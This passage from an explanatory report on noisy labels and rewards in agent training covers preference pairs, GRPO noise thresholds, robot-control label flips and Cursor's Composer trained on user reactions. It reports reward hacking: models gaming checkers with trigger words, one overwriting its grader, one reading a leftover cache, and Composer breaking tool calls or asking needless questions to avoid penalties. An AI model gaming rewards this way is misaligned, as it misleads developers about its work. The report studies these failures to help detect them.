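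That guide gives a swap rate of 0.05 to 0.2 for most human annotation, but developers rarely know the rate for agent traces. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the rate is known, but in practice they try several values and keep the one that works best on other data. If the same judge labeled that data, it will have the same kinds of errors. Measuring the rate directly requires a sample of pairs with trustworthy labels, which are expensive to get for long runs.

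The swap rate may also vary between groups of pairs. A judge that flags every correct fee waiver will swap nearly all the pairs about waivers and few of the others, so a correction based on the average rate will be wrong for both groups. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that uses a separate swap probability for each pair, though these probabilities also have to be estimated.

The formula also doesn't account for pairs in which both runs are sound or both failed, which are more common than pairs in the wrong order. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs, and a judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the sound runs. If developers randomly pair runs the judge passed with runs it flagged, 86% of the pairs will be in the right order and only 0.5% will be in the wrong order. In the remaining 14%, the judge's verdicts give no valid reason to prefer either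 run.

For its preference pairs, AgentHER keeps the run fixed and trains the model to assign it a higher probability under the new request than under the original one. The usual derivation of DPO assumes that both runs in a pair share a request, so that a term depending only on the request cancels out. That term generally doesn't cancel when the requests differ, so the method has less theoretical support than ordinary DPO. The pairs still helped in Ding's test, where leaving them out lowered the success rate from 26.5% to 24.0%.

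False failures affect the two kinds of AgentHER data differently. If a judge wrongly flags a correct fee waiver as a failure, pairing the run with a new request that fits it still gives a valid example to imitate. But the preference pair wrongly teaches the model that the run was a poor response to the original request.

### Co-Evolving Agents: learning from near misses

A model learns little from a pair of runs if the worse one is obviously bad. *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to buy a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for under $60. The agent clicked an early search result, chose the right size and bought the curtain without checking whether it was washable or within the budget. An earlier method, ETO, pairs such failures with successful expert runs.

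Jung and colleagues train a second agent to fail in more instructive ways. It learns only from pairs of failed runs, preferring the higher-scoring run in each pair. On the curtain task, the second agent compared several products and checked the size, price and washability, but still didn't fully satisfy the request. Its run scored 0.75, while the careless run scored 0.50. The main agent then learns from pairs that match an expert run with a failure from either agent, and from pairs of failures. The two agents take turns training for three to five rounds.

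The second agent produced more near misses, which Jung and colleagues define as failures that score at least 0.6. Near misses rose from 5.4% to 14.1% of all runs on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, but only from 22.7% to 25.0% on the shopping tasks. The table gives the main agent's average score out of 100, including partial credit.

| Model and method | Shopping | Science, familiar | Science, new | Database queries |
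|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ETO | 63.0 | 65.6 | 55.5 | 49.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Co-Evolving Agents | 66.7 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ETO | 65.7 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Co-Evolving Agents | 72.5 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 69.1 |

The average gain is 4.7 points for Llama and 6.7 for Qwen. Jung and colleagues report 5.8 for Llama, but their four scores don't average to the figure they give. Using a second agent trained to succeed instead of fail gave a score of only 62.8 on the shopping tasks with Llama, so having two agents doesn't alone explain the gain.

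Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The method also needs expert runs and scores that distinguish bad failures from near misses, whereas most production labels only mark a run as passed or failed. A judge could supply finer scores, but it would probably rank more pairs in the wrong order when the two runs are close in quality, and the method creates many such pairs.

### Failed tool calls that stay in context

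A failed tool call can also do harm during the run itself, because the call and its error message normally stay in the text that the model reads at every later step. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that text consisted of failed calls and their error messages in *The Cost of Failure*. In ALFWorld, the household game, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed calls and in 6.7% of runs where failed calls and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text.

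Harder tasks cause more errors, so this comparison doesn't show that the errors caused the harm. Wang and colleagues therefore copied unfinished runs and continued the copies from the same point, with the same number of actions left. In some copies they inserted failed calls that had no effect on the game, and in others neutral text of the same length.

| Inserted turns | Change with failed calls | Change with neutral text |
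|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

Inserting failed calls lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral text did. With three insertions, most of the harm came from the extra length. Deleting one real failed call raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, though in a different set of runs. A harness could remove old failed calls from the model's context while keeping them in the stored trace. That could also remove useful information, since a real error message may help the agent decide what to try next.

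Wang and colleagues instead trained models to make fewer failed calls, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, and training scores each attempt against the others, once for success and once for the share of its tool calls that worked. It then combines the two scores:

$$A = (1-\lambda)A_{\text{success}} + \lambda A_{\text{valid calls}}$$

If every attempt fails, the success scores are all zero, but one attempt can still score higher than another on the share of its tool calls that worked. The tools report whether each call worked, so this score needs no judge.

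Across three types of task and two model sizes, this raised accuracy by 3.3 to 10.0 points over training on successful runs alone. The largest gain was on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, from 31.2% to 41.2%. The share of text in failed calls fell by 27% to 68%, and accuracy rose most in the settings where that share fell most.

Fewer failed calls may not be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the share of working calls to the reward instead of scoring it separately. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, accuracy rose from 17.8% to 20.9%, even though the share of text from failed calls grew from 23.7% to 36.1%.

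The signal also doesn't measure whether a working call was the right one. All three of the York agent's calls worked, so its run would get the highest possible score for valid calls, higher than a run that recovered from a failed search and booked the right day.

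## Reinforcement learning with wrong rewards: three studies

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training use stored runs, so developers can check the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes new attempts throughout training, and a program or judge gives each one a score, called the *reward*. Nobody can check all the rewards in advance, and a program or judge that wrongly scores one kind of attempt may repeat the mistake thousands of times. Three studies from 2026 measured how wrong rewards affect a model. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because the studies introduced errors in different ways.

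### How GRPO works

All three studies use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer *i*, and $\bar{r}$ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative.

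Suppose only the first of four answers is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so *A* is 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for the others. If the checker also accepts the second answer, *A* is 1 for both, and training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. If the checker instead rejects the right answer, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

### How errors weaken the signal

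Let FN be the share of right answers that the checker marks wrong (false failures), and FP the share of wrong answers that it marks right (missed failures). A right answer then has an expected reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong answer has an expected reward of FP. The gap between them is

$$J = (1 - FN) - FP = 1 - FN - FP$$

With FN = 0.3 and FP = 0.2, right answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, which is half the gap that error-free rewards would give. With FN = 0.6 and FP = 0.5, the averages are 0.4 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, so *J* is −0.1 and training favours the wrong answers. If both error rates equal *e*, *J* is 1 − 2*e*, the same factor as in the correction for swapped preference pairs above.

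GRPO also divides by *s*, so the gap in *A* between right and wrong answers is *J*/*s*. If the model gets a question right half of the time, the errors in the first example reduce this gap from 2.0 to 1.0. If it gets the question right only one time in ten, they reduce the gap from 3.3 to 1.2, about a third of its original size. Wrong rewards therefore shrink the gap more on questions that the model finds very hard or very easy.

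### What "Rate or Fate?" proves

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where training leads if this gap stays the same. They sort the answers to a question into right and wrong ones and follow *p*, the model's chance of giving a wrong one. In the simplest case, *p* changes on average at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor on the right is positive, so the direction depends only on the sign of *J*. If *J* is above zero, *p* falls towards 0 however noisy the rewards are. If *J* is zero, *p* has no tendency to move, and if *J* is negative, *p* rises towards 1. Hence the title: above the threshold, errors change the rate of learning but not the model's fate.

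The proof assumes that the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the answer is right, not on what it says. It also assumes small training steps, and its equation describes the average change, ignoring the random variation from sampling a group of eight. The model must also get the question right sometimes, because *p* stays at 1 if it starts there.

The result also leaves out the *KL penalty*, a common addition that pulls the model back towards its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles where the penalty and the reward balance. Wrong rewards weaken the reward's effect, so they lower the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

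Even without the penalty, the slowdown can be large. Late in training, the error remaining after *t* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² with correct rewards, but to 1/*t* if there are any false failures. With false failures, cutting the error to a hundredth therefore takes about 100 times as many steps, instead of 10 times as many.

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used tests to decide whether each program was right, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

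| FN | FP | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The experiment supports the threshold because the direction changes where the theory predicts, and each figure is an average of five training runs. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy rewards were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that they would ever have caught up.

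At *J* = 0.3, missed failures did more harm than false failures. Rad and colleagues cite their late-training rates as support for this, but those rates predict that false failures would do more harm. The formula for the gap in *A* explains the result better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the gap is about 1.6 with only false failures and 0.7 with only missed ones, so the model should learn faster at first with only false failures.

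### Why "Noisy Data is Destructive" finds no safe level

Random flips are unusual mistakes. If the answer key for a question is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer to it. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied these consistent errors in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

An earlier study reported that a model learned mathematics nearly as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Its wrong keys were incorrect answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these keys and found that 8 were correct, either because the question had several valid answers or because the checker hadn't recognised an equivalent form. They then checked the whole set using language models, verification software and manual review of samples. They removed 16.4% of the keys, which left 12,769 questions with wrong keys.

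They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these questions and scored its single most likely answer on competition problems. When every key was wrong, the model scored 8.5 to 10.0 points lower than after training on correct keys. The loss was about 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and it grew steadily with the share of wrong keys. Zhu and Kang found measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe level of wrong keys. The steady trend is more convincing than the 1.5-point difference, which would mean little by itself.

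Zhu and Kang also tried five algorithms meant to improve on GRPO, with half of the keys wrong. None gained more than 2 points over GRPO on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. One of the five corrects for label errors. It still failed when given the true error rate, probably because it assumes that errors are random, whereas a wrong key repeats the same error each time it is used.

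With one attempt per problem, the model did no worse after training entirely on wrong answer keys than it had at the start. By the theory above, it should have done worse, since right answers never earned a reward. Rewarding any answer in the required format, right or wrong, worked at least as well as using wrong keys, so some of the improvement on such benchmarks comes from learning how to present an answer, which doesn't require correct rewards. With several attempts per problem, training on wrong keys left the model up to 6.1 points below its starting level.

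The other experiment used real human mistakes. Zhu and Kang took 600 database questions, each with a reference query, and found that 372 (62%) had an error in the question or the query. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions, letting the models revise a query over several turns. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a test set with corrected answers. This is the more useful result for developers, although 62% is a very high error rate.

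### Why other models seem to tolerate 70%

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used the model's own mistakes as answer keys. To corrupt a question's key, they sampled 96 answers and used the most common wrong one. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs, usually with 2,048 questions.

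Most models scored close to those trained on correct answer keys when up to 30% of the keys were wrong. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the keys were wrong. Performance got worse for Qwen on graph puzzles and for Llama on mathematics and science once half of the keys were wrong.

The Qwen result is less surprising given how little data the Qwen models needed. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on a mathematics benchmark after training on eight questions with correct keys. At 70% corruption, 614 of the 2,048 keys are still correct. Llama needed at least 512 questions to improve much on new problems, even with correct keys.

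Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what the models learned before reinforcement learning. On mathematics, Llama's rewards during training were nearly the same no matter how many answer keys were wrong, which suggests that it memorised whatever answers the keys contained. A judge also found that Llama's reasoning often failed to support its answer, even when the answer was right.

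To test this explanation, they gave a Llama model further training on mathematical text and then on worked solutions. It could then improve with 70% of the answer keys wrong, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version could not. Worked solutions alone weren't enough. This is good evidence that preparation matters, though they tested only one small model and one subject.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

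| | Rad and colleagues | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Random flips, new for each answer | The model's own wrong answers as keys, rechecked | The model's most common wrong answer as key, no recheck reported |
| Models | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and five larger models | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, up to 8B |
| Tasks | Python problems | Mathematics, database queries | Mathematics, science, graph puzzles |
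| Scoring | Success on the first attempt | The single most likely answer | Average of 16 sampled answers |

Rad and colleagues are more optimistic about noise than Zhu and Kang because the two papers study different kinds of error. With random flips, right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average for every question. When 30% of the answer keys are wrong, the rewards are perfect for 70% of the questions and push the model in the wrong direction on the rest. The average *J* may be similar in both cases, but with wrong keys the model has to learn from both groups of questions.

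Zhu and Kang created their errors in much the same way as Rahman and colleagues. Much of their disagreement comes instead from how they define success. Zhu and Kang measure how far a model falls below one trained on correct keys, so any loss counts against it. The 70% figure means that the model kept improving, which it can do while losing several points to wrong keys. By that standard, Zhu and Kang's model also tolerated a lot of noise.

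Correct answers among the supposedly wrong keys may explain a little more. If 16.4% of the corrupted keys in the other study were also correct, a nominal corruption rate of 70% would really be about 59%. That can't explain why Llama did worse than Qwen, since their keys were made the same way. The scoring method probably matters little, because Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored only the most likely answer. They also kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which may have made learning easier. Nobody has run both set-ups on the same model and questions, so it is uncertain how much each difference matters.

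Other experiments support the view that the effect of wrong rewards depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of wrong rewards. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate (*J* = 0.4).

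### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Wrong rewards can do harm even when the average error rate is low, if the errors follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker with deliberate blind spots. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models rarely wrote that word at first, so the checker made few mistakes. During training they learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for correct rewards.

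When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to ordinary calculations, and accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. False failures that followed a pattern did much less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as usual.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports more reassuring results, but in its controlled experiments, the errors changed each time a question came up. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't represent a checker that keeps making the same mistakes. *J* can also fall during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

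Weak tests aren't always disastrous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which incomplete tests for Python problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely affected held-out accuracy. A developer who looked only at the reward would still have overestimated the improvement. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a useful way to check, before training, which tasks have tests that accept wrong programs.

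### What changes for agents

The three studies mostly use reasoning tasks in which the model gives a single answer. The database query task is closest to an agent's work because the model can revise its queries. An agent may take dozens of steps, and *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual form of GRPO as giving the whole run one reward of 0 or 1.

A wrong reward then affects every step. If the York run receives a reward of 1 because a reservation exists, training reinforces both the search for 6 May and the harmless calendar lookup. With the correct reward of 0, training would discourage both. Only comparisons across many runs can separate their effects.

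Those comparisons need many more runs when rewards are wrong. Suppose a better search raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to 60%. With correct rewards, it takes roughly 200 runs per search before the difference is twice its standard error. If *J* is 0.5, the expected difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, and the number of runs per search rises to about 800. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACE* that rewards for final outcomes are already sparse and highly variable when runs have tens or hundreds of tool calls.

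Their remedy is to reward individual turns, which gives the model more feedback. Using a judge to assign those rewards would be risky, because the judges in the restart experiment above mostly marked steps that didn't lower the chance of success. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

An agent's checker is also likely to repeat its mistakes. The judge in the earlier example caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of sound runs, so its *J* is 0.85, far above the threshold. But suppose it flags every correct fee waiver for an out-of-stock item and passes every run that wrongly charges the $5 fee. On those tasks *J* is −1, and the agent will learn to charge the fee. Rewards from users' reactions could also be consistently wrong on some kinds of task.

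Tasks that the agent never completes are another problem. With correct rewards, all eight runs of such a task score 0 and training ignores them. If a judge passes 10% of failed runs, there is a 57% chance that it passes at least one of these eight failures. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many groups, but if the judge mostly passes runs with a confident closing message, training will reinforce such messages.

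Agents may also be able to change the test itself. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a small model could overwrite the program that graded it. It eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and its real success rate fell to 1.2%.

### Flipped labels in robot control: PAVE

*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of wrong labels in robot control, which has longer sequences of actions. A separate model scores 20-action segments from earlier runs and labels the best 30% for each task as positive and the rest as negative. Instead of using GRPO, the method trains the robot's model on both kinds of segment, with the label as part of the input. When the model is in use, it always gets the positive label.

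The researchers flipped some of these labels at random and tested the resulting models on two sets of simulated tasks. They also shuffled all the labels within each task, which removes nearly all the information in them.

| Labels | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% flipped | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% flipped | 82.7% | 41.1% |
| All shuffled | 81.7% | 39.6% |

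Informative labels improved performance on LIBERO-Plus by only 5.3 points. Flipping 10% of them lowered performance from 87.0% to 83.8%, removing about 60% of that benefit, and flipping 20% removed about 80%. On RoboTwin, the losses were 50% and 73%. These are averages over five training runs, and the differences from the original labels are several times larger than the usual variation between runs.

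The losses may be this large partly because positive labels are the minority. If positive and negative labels are equally likely to be flipped, a 10% flip rate makes about 21% of the positive labels wrong, and a 20% rate makes 37% wrong. The original labels also come from a model and contain mistakes, so the true error rates are higher than 10% and 20%. Zhao and colleagues caution that random flips are only one kind of noise. If the scoring model consistently undervalued the rare moves a robot uses to recover from a mistake, few labels would be wrong, but the robot could lose the ability to recover.

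## Training on users' reactions: Cursor's Composer

The three studies above could measure the effect of wrong rewards because the researchers knew which answers were right. A company that trains a model on its users' reactions has no known right answers to check those reactions against. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, described how it trains its own coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, also describes two ways the model learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

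SpaceX has since bought the company, completing the purchase in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product became Grok Build in November but kept its harness.

### A new version every five hours

Coding models mostly learn in simulations, where they work on copies of real code and tests check the result. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent isn't. Jackson and colleagues therefore add a second kind of training that uses real sessions:

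1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from users' sessions.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training updates the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, to check that it hasn't become clearly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers. In Microsoft's Skill Optimization, a developer decides whether to approve each release, but with several releases a day, Cursor probably has to rely mostly on the tests for that decision.

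This training can only improve a model that is already good. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people wouldn't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. A strange answer also does more harm here than in a simulation because a real user has to deal with it.

### Why the rewards are noisy

Cassano says the rewards come from signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. Cursor keeps the details secret. A happy user may have overlooked a bug, and an unhappy one may have asked for something impossible.

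Live sessions also produce only one run for each user's request, whereas in a simulation GRPO can compare 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task. With a single run, a low reward may mean that the model worked badly or that the task was hard.

Large batches help because unrelated accidents tend to cancel out. Suppose a better habit raises the share of happy users from 70% to 71%. The difference reaches twice its standard error after about 17,000 sessions with the habit and as many without it. A small batch would mostly train the model on chance differences.

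The sessions should also come from the version in training, which is what *on-policy* means. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain why. They worked on Tab, an earlier Cursor model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Their method rests on the formula

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

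The left side is the direction in which to change the weights θ to raise the average reward *R*. The right side is an average over the actions *a* that the model π takes in situations *s*, which developers can estimate from recorded sessions. The formula holds only if the model with the current weights chose those actions. After an update, the old sessions no longer meet this condition because they were recorded with the previous version.

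Suppose users find Composer's explanations too long. In sessions with the old version, shorter explanations get better reactions, and a few training updates fix the problem. If training continues on those sessions, it will keep shortening explanations that are already short enough. Jackson and colleagues give this overshooting as a reason for releasing new versions so often.

Cassano says that processors sit idle for long periods while fresh data comes in from users' sessions. Long tasks will make fresh data harder to collect, because an agent that works alone for several hours gets feedback less often. Composer's users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit. Feedback on long tasks may be more reliable, though, because the user judges a finished result.

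### What the live comparison measured

Cursor evaluated the training on Composer 1.5 with an *A/B test*, which gives different users different versions at the same time. Edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and wait time (latency) fell by 10.3%.

The latency figure must be a relative change, so the other two probably are as well. For example, if 80% of edits survived before, 81.8% would survive now, and if 10% of sessions led to a dissatisfied message before, 9.7% would do so now. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. With Cursor's traffic, even changes this small could easily be real, but users would hardly notice the changes in edit survival and dissatisfied messages.

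Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe similar measurements that Cursor takes when it tests changes to the harness. Cursor checks what share of the agent's proposed code changes remain after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's replies. If the user moves on to the next feature, the agent probably did its job, and if the user pastes in an error message, it probably didn't.

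These are useful signs of whether people could work with the result, but rather weak evidence of code quality. Code with a security hole can stay in place for years if nobody notices, and good code may be removed the next day because the user changed the plan. The York traveller would probably have thanked the agent for booking her train, and a judge reading her reply would have counted a failure as a success.

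Some of the reward also comes from the edits, so the comparison may partly measure what training optimised directly. A model can also raise the share of edits that survive by attempting only safe ones, so the number of attempts matters too. The retrained Tab model, for example, made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the benefit was fewer interruptions, which is useful in an autocomplete tool but would be a poor result for an agent asked to fix a bug.

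Cursor has separate tests for some of what these measures miss. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests that cover the quality of code and comments, vague requests, and questions that the agent should answer without editing anything. Scores on those tests from before and after the live training would be better evidence of quality than the survival of edits.

### The broken tool calls

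Composer sometimes writes a tool call that the harness can't carry out. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data, which meant that a broken call avoided the bad reward for failing a task. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Simple numbers show why this paid. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. If the chance of success is *p*, an honest attempt is worth

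$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

on average. At *p* = 0.2 that is −0.6, while a discarded run counts as 0. Breaking the call is therefore better for the model's reward whenever *p* is below 50%.

A model can learn to make broken calls even if the runs containing them never enter its training data. Training makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely, because most of them end badly. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so the responses that training leaves alone, including broken calls, become more likely without being rewarded.

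The threshold can also be higher than 50%. Many training methods subtract a batch's average reward before the update. If the agent succeeds in 80% of the recorded runs, that average is +0.6, and attempting a task is better than breaking the call only if the attempt's expected reward is higher than that. The agent then has an incentive to break the call on every task with less than an 80% chance of success. Cursor hasn't published its actual rewards, so these figures only illustrate the incentive.

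Cursor deliberately uses the same arithmetic for Tab. In the simplified version that Tab's developers describe, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. Tab should therefore make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Staying silent is sensible for Tab, whose users can just keep typing, but Cursor accidentally gave Composer the same way to avoid a penalty.

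Discarding a failed run is a kind of label error, even though nobody wrote a wrong label, because training treats the failure as neither good nor bad. As a result, the logged success rate can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose an agent receives 100 easy tasks, with a 90% success rate, and 100 hard ones, with a 20% success rate. It then learns to quit partway through 80 of the hard tasks.

| | Attempts everything | Breaks off 80 hard tasks |
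|---|---|---|
| Runs left in the data | 200 | 120 |
| Successes | 110 | 94 |
| Success rate in the data | 55% | 78% |
| Share of all tasks completed | 55% | 47% |

The measured figure would still be 78% with ten times as many tasks. A larger batch reduces the effect of random errors in the rewards, but it doesn't correct for missing failures, because the same kind of failure is missing from every batch.

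Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success is the better choice, because its expected reward is −0.6.

Developers can still leave some interrupted runs out of training. Heule and Katz sort tool errors by cause, and one category is for outages at outside providers, such as a web search service. Punishing the model for an outage would create a false failure, and leaving those runs out is fairly safe because the model can't cause an outage. Timeouts are harder to classify, since a search may time out because the tool is slow or because the model wrote an inefficient query. If developers discard all timeouts, the model could learn to cause them.

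A similar problem can arise with runs that exceed the length limit. Some researchers leave these out of training, since an unfinished run may not show whether the approach was sound. The Composer 2 report cites mixed results from this. One group found that short and medium-length answers became clearer and more accurate, while another found that outputs grew too quickly. The growth would be expected if running over the limit no longer carried a penalty. Cursor saw no benefit from leaving out the long runs in small tests and kept them in.

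### Questions instead of edits

The second episode was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the lower reward for a bad edit by not writing code. It learned to do this by asking the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky.

Asking a clarifying question is often the right thing to do. If a user tells the agent to "clean up the login code", asking what should stay the same may save a lot of trouble. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and to avoid editing too eagerly. A person or judge reading one of these sessions could easily have approved of the question.

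Cursor noticed the problem because it monitored how often Composer edited code, and that rate was falling steeply. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk of the reward function kept the incentive to ask questions from reversing, even if users got tired of answering them. They don't explain the quirk. They changed the reward function, and the editing rate stabilised.

The share of edits that survive would have been a poor way to detect this problem. A model that avoids risky edits makes mostly safe ones, which users tend to keep, so the share could have risen while the agent did less. A model that hardly edits at all would also score well on a test of whether it avoids unnecessary edits. Developers need to track both how often the agent attempts the work and how well its attempts turn out.

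Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when their work isn't done, whereas in a simulation a cheating model gets a higher score. A model did cheat in one of Cursor's later simulated tasks, where it was supposed to rebuild a deleted function but recovered part of it from a leftover cache file. But users' annoyance helps only if it affects the reward. In the first episode, Cursor discarded the examples that would have recorded that annoyance, and in the second, Cursor noticed the problem in a chart of editing rates.

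### Composer 2.5: feedback at the faulty step

It is also hard to tell from a user's reaction to a whole session which step prompted it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a way to correct a single step in runs that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. In its example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and continues with valid calls. One mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning does little to correct it.

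Cursor instead inserts a short hint into the text just before the mistake, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools. It then compares the model's probabilities for that step with and without the hint. The model with the hint serves as a *teacher*, and the model without it is the *student*. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Next tool call | Student (no hint) | Teacher (hint) |
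|---|---|---|
| A tool that doesn't exist | 60% | 2% |
| The correct search tool | 30% | 88% |
| Other tools | 10% | 10% |

Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, for that turn only. It does this by reducing the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. In one common form, with *p* for the student and *q* for the teacher, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

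In the table this is about 1.72. If training changed the student's probabilities to 10%, 80% and 10%, the value would fall to 0.08, and the model would usually choose the right tool without a hint. The reward for the whole run still applies, so the model continues to learn whether its overall approach worked.

The teacher discourages a bad step, as a penalty would, but also shows what to do instead. Supervised fine-tuning would require someone to write the correct response, whereas here the model produces it once it has the hint.

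The method still depends on choosing the right step for the hint. This is easy when the model calls a missing tool, because the harness reports the error immediately. But Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, where no error message shows which step went wrong. Judges often mark the wrong step, as in the restart experiment, so hints based on their labels could end up in the wrong place. A misplaced reminder of the available tools would probably do little harm, since a model about to make a valid call would make much the same call after seeing the list. But a hint with false advice, such as to charge the $5 fee on an order that qualifies for a waiver, would train the model to make that mistake.

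Composer 2.5 did better than Composer 2, but Cursor also trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and made the tasks harder during training. Cursor published no comparison with and without the hints, so it is unclear how much the hints contributed to the improvement.

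## Whether measured gains are real: repeated runs

Most of the gains described so far come from a single *learning run*, meaning one complete pass from the original agent to a finished prompt, skill or set of lessons. A second learning run can give a different result. For example, AdaGEPA's 2.5-point gain disappeared in a larger study.

*The Resolution Hypothesis*, published in November 2026, measures how large these differences are. The researchers, mostly at ShanghaiTech University and ByteDance, completed 1,030 learning runs using seven methods and six models. None of the methods changes the models' weights. Four of them, including GEPA, change text that the agent reads, and the other three rework larger parts of the harness.

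### Luck in testing and luck in learning

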